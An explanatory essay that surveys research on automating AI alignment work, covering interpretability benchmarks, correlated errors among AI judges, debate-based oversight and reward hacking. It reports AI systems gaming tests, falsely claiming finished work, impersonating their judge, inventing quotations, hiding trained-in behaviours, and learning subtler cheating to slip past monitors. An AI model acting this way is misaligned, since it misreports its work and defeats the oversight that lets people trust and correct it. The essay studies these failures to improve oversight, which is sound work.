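So far there are only a few benchmarks for safety research, and each covers a small part of it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The agents used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. An agent had to pick the feature that best represented a given concept, such as the Portuguese language, from 131,072 features, by writing its own test sentences and seeing which features responded. A careful agent would include English sentences about Portuguese, to rule out a feature that responds to the topic instead of the language.

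The best agent scored 65.8, against 85.6 for features chosen by experts. Agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts and ignore the wrong ones (92.9 against 98.9). They did much worse when Tan and colleagues amplified the chosen feature to see whether the model would produce more of the concept, with the best agent scoring 31.5 and the experts' features 57.8. This weakness matters for safety because a laboratory that wants to suppress deception needs the feature that causes it, and a feature that merely appears alongside it might be useless. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often designed a sensible experiment and then misread the result.

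frmsaul wants a single large benchmark covering all of safety research. It would tell researchers which tasks they can delegate and to which models, and it might expose a model that deliberately does worse on safety work than it could. It would also give developers something to compete over. Some safety research makes AI more capable too, but frmsaul isn't very worried about that, because so much talent and money already goes into capabilities.

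### Does automation favour capability research?

Capability research already has many more tasks with a clear number to improve than alignment research does, and it also gets more reliable feedback from customers. If a company's benchmarks are misleading and its new model is no more useful than the last, customers won't pay more for it. The company loses money and tries again. Alignment research has no equally reliable signal. A model that only appears aligned may pass every test and sell well, and people have to rely on their own judgement to notice the difference. If they find out only when the model is powerful enough to do serious harm, they may not get to try again. Automation could therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research, however much effort goes into automating both. Even Carlsmith thinks it very possible that capability research is inherently easier to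 automate.

The pace of the August study may also be hard to sustain. The agents could try so many ideas because each took half an hour of training on one processor. Some faults may appear only after an agent has been working for days, and fixes for those would take far longer to test.

The objection is much weaker for ordinary empirical alignment research than for conceptual research, where experiments settle few questions. Customers notice when a model invents facts, so companies have commercial reasons to fix that. Many other alignment experiments resemble work in biology or computer science, where people have a reasonable record of telling good results from bad.

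Anthropic argues that automating work on well-specified problems could also help with harder, vaguer ones. Wen and colleagues point out that delegation would free researchers to spend more time on the vaguer problems that most need human judgement. More ambitiously, Anthropic hopes that agents will discover weak-to-strong methods that work in many fields. It could then use these methods to train AI systems to judge "fuzzier" work, such as whether someone has planned a research project well.

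Checking whether that training has worked is difficult, because calculating a PGR requires the ceiling, and measuring the ceiling requires correct answers. For research plans, that would mean a collection of plans that people already know to be good or bad. Anthropic could instead test a method on tasks that have correct answers and assume that it carries over to research plans, but the April methods did not reliably carry over even from chat to code.

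For some kinds of checking, researchers can create the correct answers themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Because the researchers knew the answers, they could measure how much each auditing tool helped. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58%.

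Agents could try to improve on that number as they did in the August study, and better auditing tools would help people check research that has no score. But the results depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. When it had learned from documents describing the behaviour, investigators with the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if the model had also been through the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A developer looking for a fault that nobody planted won't know which of these cases the fault resembles.

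## Why could honest automated research still reach a wrong verdict on safety?

A company that has built a new model must decide whether the model is safe enough to use. No single experiment can settle that, so someone has to weigh many results together and reach a verdict. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this verdict an "overall safety assessment". It is an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

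Bowkis and colleagues imagine a chain of models in which AI agents and human researchers study how to align the next model and then assess its risk. If the assessed risk is low enough, the company starts using the new model, which then helps assess its own successor. The assessment therefore has to be right about both the new model's aims and whether people will be able to judge the research it produces.

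Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with no hidden aims could still produce research that looks convincing, passes human review and leads a company to judge a dangerous model safe. Such agents needn't be perfectly behaved, and might sometimes game a score. Bowkis and colleagues set aside two other ways this plan could fail. A scheming agent could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next model, though in that second case the company would at least know that it had failed.

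### Judgements that nobody can check directly

The only direct way to find out whether a powerful model would do serious harm is to give it the chance, which is too dangerous. Researchers therefore have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, small models deliberately trained to misbehave, or tools that read a model's internal activity. They must then judge how much the proxy reveals about the powerful model. For example, if a model answers honestly in a thousand test conversations, somebody still has to decide what that implies about how it would behave while running a company's computers for a month with little supervision.

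Somebody also has to combine the results into one probability, decide which research directions deserve resources, and check whether the work as a whole has gaps. A company could have a hundred sound studies that all miss the fault that matters.

All of these are hard-to-supervise tasks, on which people make systematic errors of judgement. People can supervise a task that is hard to define if they can reliably judge the answers. For example, it is hard to write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so they can train a model to find them and check its answers. People are much less reliable at judging whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a larger one. If agents learn from human ratings of such judgements, they will learn the raters' mistakes, and reviewers who make the same mistakes may then approve the results.

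Even if a company delegates only clear-cut tasks, its agents still have to make judgment calls. An agent that attacks a model in search of bad behaviour, for example, has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, how to interpret ambiguous responses and what to report. Those choices affect the conclusions people draw later.

Other sciences have the same trouble and usually recover. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Being wrong for decades did little harm in that case, but a company that mistakes a scheming model for a safe one may deploy it before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, so researchers can learn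 from failures for now. Their argument is strongest for models so capable that a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find than human ones

Human alignment research contains errors too, but one reason to expect worse from automated research is that training favours work that reviewers approve. Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers can recognise 80. Training against the reviewers' objections might remove 72 of those 80 but would leave the 20 that they can't recognise. The agent would then make only 28 errors, and its work would look far better, but reviewers would catch only 8 of the 28, or 29%, compared with 80% before training.

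Agents may also make mistakes that a person never would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. A reviewer who thought to look at the file name would spot this immediately. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model could detect a test from details that no human reviewer would think to check.

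Agents can also write more papers than people can read carefully, and when an assessment cites thousands of them, they may be connected in ways that nobody has noticed. An agent could pick out the few most important papers, but then people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent might instead run a few new studies designed to capture the findings of the larger body of research. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions. Its accuracy would serve as a score for how well the new studies summarize the original research.

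*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking a sample of the work for signs that people have stopped understanding it. If a quarter of the work has this problem, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. If only 1% of the work has the problem, 17 audits have about a 16% chance, and reaching 99% would take about 460. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a general loss of understanding than a rare, decisive mistake. It also works only if the auditors recognise the problem when they see it.

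In the longer run, the case for a model's safety might depend on arguments that people can't follow at all. And copies of one model share their training and parameters, so they may all overlook the same thing.

Bowkis and colleagues cite many errors in current models. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. This is evidence that models misreport their work, but people found these errors without much trouble, so it doesn't show that model errors are harder to find than human ones. Most of the comparison with human researchers rests on reasoning rather than measurement, though there is now a good deal of evidence for the claim about shared errors.

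### Ten favourable results

Shared errors change how strongly a set of favourable results supports a verdict of safety. Suppose a company thinks that a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. It then gets ten favourable results, each three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies err independently, each result multiplies the odds of safety by three. The odds become 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.002%.

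Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten studies share a flaw that would make them favourable whatever the model was like. They might all assume the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, for example. Suppose also that, without the flaw, a safe model always passes each test and an unsafe one passes a third of the time. Then

P(ten passes | safe) = 1

P(ten passes | unsafe) = 0.05 + 0.95 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

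P(unsafe | ten passes) ≈ 0.05 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 4.8%

The risk is almost 3,000 times what it would be if the studies were independent, although each study on its own looks nearly as informative as before. Running more studies of the same kind barely reduces the risk, because nearly all of what remains comes from the flaw they share.

The result is worse if safe models sometimes fail. The table's last column assumes that, without the flaw, a safe model passes each test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, so a safe model is still three times as likely to pass.

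| Favourable results, with no failures | Chance unsafe if studies are independent | With a 5% chance of a shared flaw, safe model always passes | With a 5% chance of a shared flaw, safe model passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 26.8% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| 20 | under 0.000001% | 4.8% | 23.2% |

In the last column, the risk falls at first and then rises. A safe model that passes each test 90% of the time would pass twenty in a row only about 12% of the time, so a perfect record starts to suggest that the tests share a flaw. After twenty passes, the chance of such a flaw has risen from 5% to 46%.

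Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police identity parades. They calculated that, starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty if 1% of parades are biased against the suspect. They also cite a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found guilty.

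A study that doesn't share the flaw provides much stronger evidence than another that does. In the simpler case, where safe models always pass, one more favourable result from a study with an independent method would cut the risk from 4.8% to 1.6%, while ten more from studies that share the flaw would leave it at 4.8%.

The 5% figure is invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate it. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others may go unnoticed until something changes. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible could fail at once.

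### Would another company's model catch the mistake?

Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, which limits how much using several of them can help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, weaker models got inflated grades, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the marker had made the same mistake.

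Newer models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two responses, and worked out how many independent judges would provide as much information:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten independent judges if the correlation is 0, and as one if it is 1. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as only about 1.4.

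Some of that overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every accurate judge appear wrong. Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on three leading models to check one another. In another test, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

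Weaker models offer more independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was slightly more accurate (93.3%) than a vote of all eleven (91.5%).

Human reviewers might be more independent of automated researchers than other AI systems are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. The paper also found that, before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to err on the same subjects as the models. The models may therefore have learned human biases, which people would be poorly placed to correct. This finding rests on only five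 subject categories, though, and the resemblance disappeared in later forecasts.

### Agents that run whole projects

Running a research project involves many more choices than judging an answer or making a forecast, so agents might differ more from one another when they do it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) set out to test this and describes the agents as diverse in their methods but consistent in their results, which is reassuring only if those results are right.

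Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents test the same six hypotheses on ten years of trading data. Like human analysts, the agents disagreed because they made different but defensible choices. In their estimates of the trend in trading volume, 95% of the variation came from whether they measured volume in dollars or shares. However, the agents tried a narrower range of methods than human teams do, and the two Claude models tended to use different methods.

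Having the agents review one another's reports barely changed the spread of their results. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, their results moved much closer together, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. A company that let its agents read each other's work could therefore mistake agreement caused by copying for independent confirmation.

*Athanor* (2026) found less variety in AI research itself. Four agents looking for better ways to train a model all chose the same public dataset as their main source within an hour. None ran a controlled comparison with another source. They looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available, and their attempts to diversify failed.

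Instructions can also push many agents in the same direction. For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets. An AI auditor rejected a third of them for faults that included invented results. Among the rest, agents told to search for supporting evidence were still far more likely to support the hypothesis than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. A company can look for this source of shared error, unlike a blind spot from training, by changing the instructions and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

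### Could checking expose the errors?

Human researchers share errors too, and they don't always check for them. Gao and Xiao used agents to re-analyse ten published studies, trying other reasonable choices the original researchers could have made. Five of the ten papers claimed a kind of robustness that their own data did not support. The checks cost tens of dollars per paper, so automation could routinely provide scrutiny that people seldom have time for. But agents also decided which alternative choices were reasonable, and any bias they shared in deciding this would affect the findings.

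Replication can catch lucky results, coding errors and fabrication, but it can't catch a bad proxy if everyone who repeats the experiment uses the same one. In the worked example, repeating the experiment this way would only produce more studies with the same flaw.

Planting errors on purpose and seeing who finds them is better supported by evidence. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The systems evidently missed different errors, so using several is worthwhile. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. That is worrying for safety assessments, because a missing experiment could matter more than a mistake in one that somebody ran.

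Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a system that objects to everything would catch every error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) addresses this by showing its reviewers one clean copy of each paper and three copies with planted errors ranging from subtle to blatant. Neither study can establish how often planted errors resemble the ones researchers make by accident.

### How to measure shared errors between AI researchers

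Testing the argument of Bowkis and colleagues would require research tasks with known answers. The studies of AI judges have known answers but involve no research, and the studies of AI analysts measure disagreement rather than error because nobody knows the correct answers to their research questions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, or having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another searches for them with AI help. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* had earlier proposed giving safety researchers faulty AI work without warning them, to see whether they noticed. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that something similar might.

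One way to get both would be to mix models in which researchers had planted hidden faults, like the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues trained, with models that had none. Separate teams would investigate each model and decide whether it was safe. Some teams would be copies of one AI model, some would use other developers' models, and some would be human. The teams would have to work in isolation, because in Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that weren't isolated found and copied one another's work.

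Suppose that two AI teams each wrongly clear 20% of the faulty models. If their errors were independent, both teams would clear 4% of them. If both instead cleared 15%, the correlation between their errors would be (0.15 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80), or about 0.69. By the formula for judges, ten such teams would count as about 1.4 independent ones. The experiment needs the human teams because a well-hidden fault might fool everyone. A high correlation between AI teams would support the argument only if it were higher than the correlation between human teams on the same models.

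## Can people judge research that they could not have done themselves?

Reviewers can judge research by examining the result (output-focused evaluation) or the process that produced it (process-focused evaluation), and most real evaluation mixes the two. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a string theory textbook. A physicist can check the equations, while a reader who can't follow them can ask who wrote the book and how they checked their work.

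Carlsmith thinks judging the output works worst when neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle a question. Some alignment research resembles philosophy, which people have argued about for a very long time without agreeing. Researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is any good. Reviewers also usually have reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get a paper right, but they may have no such reason with an AI system.

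Judging the process means predicting how a system that did well on work people could check will do on work they can't. Researchers can study the system's behaviour in many settings or examine its internal workings, but a scheming system could distort that evidence. Carlsmith first considers systems that aren't scheming, and asks only whether people could evaluate research done at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating a superintelligence's research.

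Scalable oversight is the use of AI to help people judge work beyond their unaided ability. Most methods try to improve judgement of the output.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such method, called debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person decides which system is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a change to a company's software that is too large for a person to review in full. One system writes the code and another looks for mistakes in it.

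The reviewing system claims that a function gives the wrong result for a particular input. The coding system answers by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, where the function calls a library of shared code, and claims that the library doesn't work that way. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. Now the judge only has to look up which version the company runs, and the verdict on that point becomes the training signal for both systems.

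A theorem in the 2018 paper shows that, in principle, a judge limited to polynomial-time calculations can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Polynomial time means that the length of a calculation grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out which side can win from a given position in Go, with a limit on the number of turns. No judge could examine every possible game, but two debaters who disagree about the answer could play the game out, and the judge would only have to score the final board.

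Counting works in a similar way. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and its opponent disagrees. The first system must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and the opponent picks that half. After 30 halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

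The judge in a debate can have very little to check. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for any question that debate can settle, the number of steps the judge must check grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of checks.

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. It also assumes that the question breaks into steps a person can judge, and that the judge gets those steps right. In the prime-number debate, the opponent has to know the true count for each half. An opponent that knows only that the total is wrong may not know which half to dispute.

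### Errors that neither side can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but the argument had so many steps, and so few wrong ones, that neither knew where the error was. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

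A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, and therefore has none at all. One of the first two claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number.

A correct argument may also be long, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it must contain a mistake somewhere, so the judge can't distrust arguments just because they are long. Checking steps at random helps little, because a small sample will usually miss a rare error, as it does in audits of research. In the physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step before they could side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding.

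A debater with unlimited computing power could search every step of an argument for the error. If its computing power is limited, Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can essentially trust only conclusions the debater has enough computing power to verify. That excludes much of what experts know. An expert may be right to be 90% confident because of long experience, yet have no argument that a layperson could check step by step.

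Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that an error nobody can find counts against the prover, the system that made the argument. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the prover's argument contains an error that neither side can find, the estimator can give its claims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

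The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. If an argument depends on 100 independent steps, and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 90% chance of being right. If each step has a 99% chance, the whole has only a 37% chance. Few people could tell 99.9% confidence from 99%, but the verdict depends on the difference. An honest prover can count on winning only with a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities don't greatly affect the conclusion. In the software example, the coder could supply many overlapping tests, so that no single test has to be decisive. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the judge will reject its claim even if it is true. This is safer than accepting false claims, but it is unclear how often the case for a model's safety would be stable.

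The theory is also still changing. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors corrected the error in the current version, dated July 2026.

### Splitting up the judging

Another approach divides the judge's task into parts. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people first train AI assistants on tasks they can judge unaided. The assistants then help people rate work on harder tasks. Those ratings train a reward model, which predicts the score a person would give, and the reward model's scores train a better assistant. The process repeats with harder tasks. To judge a safety study, for example, a person might have one assistant check the statistics and another look for test questions that leaked into the training data.

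The person still has to decide what all the findings imply together, and that may be as hard as the original question. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way to combine correlated evidence. Even if assistants correctly confirmed that every study in a safety assessment was done as described, the person would still have to estimate how likely the studies were to share a flaw. Asking another assistant for that estimate won't help much if people can't judge its answer.

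Barnes and Christiano encountered a simpler version of this problem. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading when taken together. They had the debaters also argue about what the claims implied as a whole. This lets the honest debater object, but the judge must again weigh the whole argument.

Carlsmith also doubts that splitting up a task can make up for a large gap in expertise. He thinks a giant team of average online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if each worker had a small part of the task and AI systems debated the relevant points for them.

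### Training on tasks that people can check

Developers could also train a system on tasks where people can recognise good work, and hope that it does equally good work where they can't. For example, they might train it to predict whether published experiments will replicate, which people can check by repeating them. They could then ask it whether a result from a small model will hold for a much larger one. Weak-to-strong training depends on a similar hope.

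Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers have to predict how the training will carry over to the second task, because nobody can score that task directly. A system that predicts replications well may have learned to weigh evidence, or it may have learned which kinds of study tend to replicate in the fields it trained on. Either would produce good scores in training, but only the ability to weigh evidence would be much use on a new kind of question.

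Carlsmith describes a possible shortcut: training a system to imitate a trusted researcher so closely that people can expect the same quality of work on questions they can't check. He considers it a very open question whether this would work, and there may be too little of any one researcher's writing to learn from. He is more hopeful about having automated researchers study the problem. They could run huge numbers of experiments on how training in one area affects behaviour in another, and people are fairly good at judging such experiments.

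### Do judges get better with help?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested several forms of help on 507 people recruited online. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar subject in science or technology, such as safety concerns about mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Some participants then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single copy of Claude that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy was 51.3% before the conversation and 48.8% after.

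The debate group started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues made sure that about half the participants held a false belief about the general subject. Debate therefore took people from worse than guessing to slightly better, but they were still wrong more than two-fifths of the time. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

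AI judges benefited less consistently from reading debates. When Carro and colleagues did not first give them false beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

People can also use AI help without a debate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers checking the paperwork in lawsuits where the defendant had not responded. With an AI assistant, they found at least as many of the defects as without it on six of the seven legal requirements, and the share of their objections that were correct did not fall on any of the seven. They sometimes relied on the assistant too much but still caught most of its mistakes. A careful reviewer could do many of the checks alone,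 such as whether the paperwork gave the debtor's address properly, so the study is only weak evidence about judging work beyond one's own ability.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured the gap in ability directly. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Sometimes the judge heard only from the proposing model, and sometimes it also heard from a critic, which was free to agree. The last column below shows the critic's effect on a 100-point score that weights recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones equally.

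| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

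The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero. The third and fourth pairs have almost the same gap in solving ability but very different results, so the gap doesn't explain the results. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique would have done about as well as a full debate.

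### When a system learns to persuade its judge

A system in training gets many chances to discover what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, using rewards from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that did not have the answers. The system soon learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

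Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a system trained on the correct answers. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The two-point gain from the critic is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. That stability matters more, because without correct answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

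The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every argument by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 50 to 150 words. They concede that this may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. When they made the judge weaker, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a design in which the systems instead work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

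Even a judge much larger than the model it rates can be easy to fool. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a very small model on school maths, using ratings from a judge six times its size. Over training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Better judges were fooled less, but Wang tested too few combinations of judge and model to separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of the gap between the two.

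In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often oversight would succeed as the gap in ability between overseer and system widens. They gave models Elo ratings, as in chess, and modelled a chain of oversight in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. They estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer, and less often if the system is stronger still. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about ten points out of eleven. The oversight estimates come from curves fitted to debates on general-knowledge questions, and nobody has observed such a chain succeed or fail. Encouragingly, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges were harder to mislead.

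In these experiments, the widest measured gap in ability at which debate clearly helped was between Gemini 3.1 Pro, the debater, and Gemini 3 Flash, the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve five times as many puzzles as Gemini 3 Flash, but it still failed more than a third of them, so it was far from superhuman at the task. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and the people in Carro's study may have been wider, but it is hard to measure.

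None of these experiments used real alignment research. The judges assessed scientific claims, legal paperwork, code, puzzles and maths, and the researchers already had correct answers to compare with the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues warn that in fields without clear answers, an AI judge may be much worse at telling a sound argument from one that only seems plausible. The software debate ended when the judge could look up a version number, but a debate over whether a small model's behaviour reveals anything about a larger one may never come down to a fact that a person can look up.

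## Can an AI researcher's aims be made reliable, and passed on to its successors?

People could rely on research they can't check if they knew the system that produced it was trying to get the answer right. Developers can't write that intention into a model directly. They have to instil it through training, which responds to what a model does, not why it does it.

### How a model learns to seek the score

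In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader, usually a program or another AI, scores each attempt. Training then makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known failure from a decade ago, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

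In a simple version of the method, the size of each adjustment depends on how far an attempt's score is above or below the average. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming task. It solves the task properly in 10 of them, and in two it tampers with the tests so that broken code passes. Those 12 attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.12. The 98 honest attempts average about 0.10, slightly below the overall average, while both cheating attempts score 1. Training will therefore push the model towards cheating, although most of its successes were honest.

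Cheating like this could be just a learned trick, or a high score could have become the model's goal. A model whose goal is to write working code and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically as long as the grader is accurate, so their training scores don't distinguish them. They start to behave differently when the grader can be fooled. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* describes the problem as an ambiguity about the real source of reward.

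### Why punishing cheating can teach better cheating

A developer could subtract points whenever a monitor catches the model cheating. But the podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing Christiano's lectures in November, said that models "sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly rather than stop". Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial". According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he argues that high rewards for good results encourage both cheating and large efforts to cover it up.

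For example, suppose success earns one point, failure earns nothing, and getting caught cheating loses one point. Honest work succeeds 20% of the time, while cheating always succeeds unless the monitor catches it.

| What the model does | Chance the monitor catches it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | none | 0.20 |
| Cheats obviously | 95% | −0.90 |
| Cheats subtly | 30% | 0.40 |

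The penalty works very well against obvious cheating. But if the model ever tries subtle cheating, training will favour it over honest work unless the monitor catches it more than 40% of the time. Raising the penalty to five points lowers that threshold to about 13%, but every false accusation then also deducts five points, and the model may learn to avoid honest methods that look suspicious.

Impossible tasks make the problem worse, because honest work on them gets no reward. Subtle cheating then scores better on average whenever the monitor catches less than half of it. OpenAI is therefore making more use of graders that reward a model for correctly reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If a correct report earned half a point, subtle cheating would score better on average only if the monitor caught less than a quarter of it. But the grader would have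 to know which tasks were broken, or the model would learn to declare every hard task impossible.

### Following goals and holding values

Better grading mostly improves what Pachocki calls goal alignment. He thinks value alignment, which means holding to general principles, matters more in the long run because a system will face situations that nobody graded.

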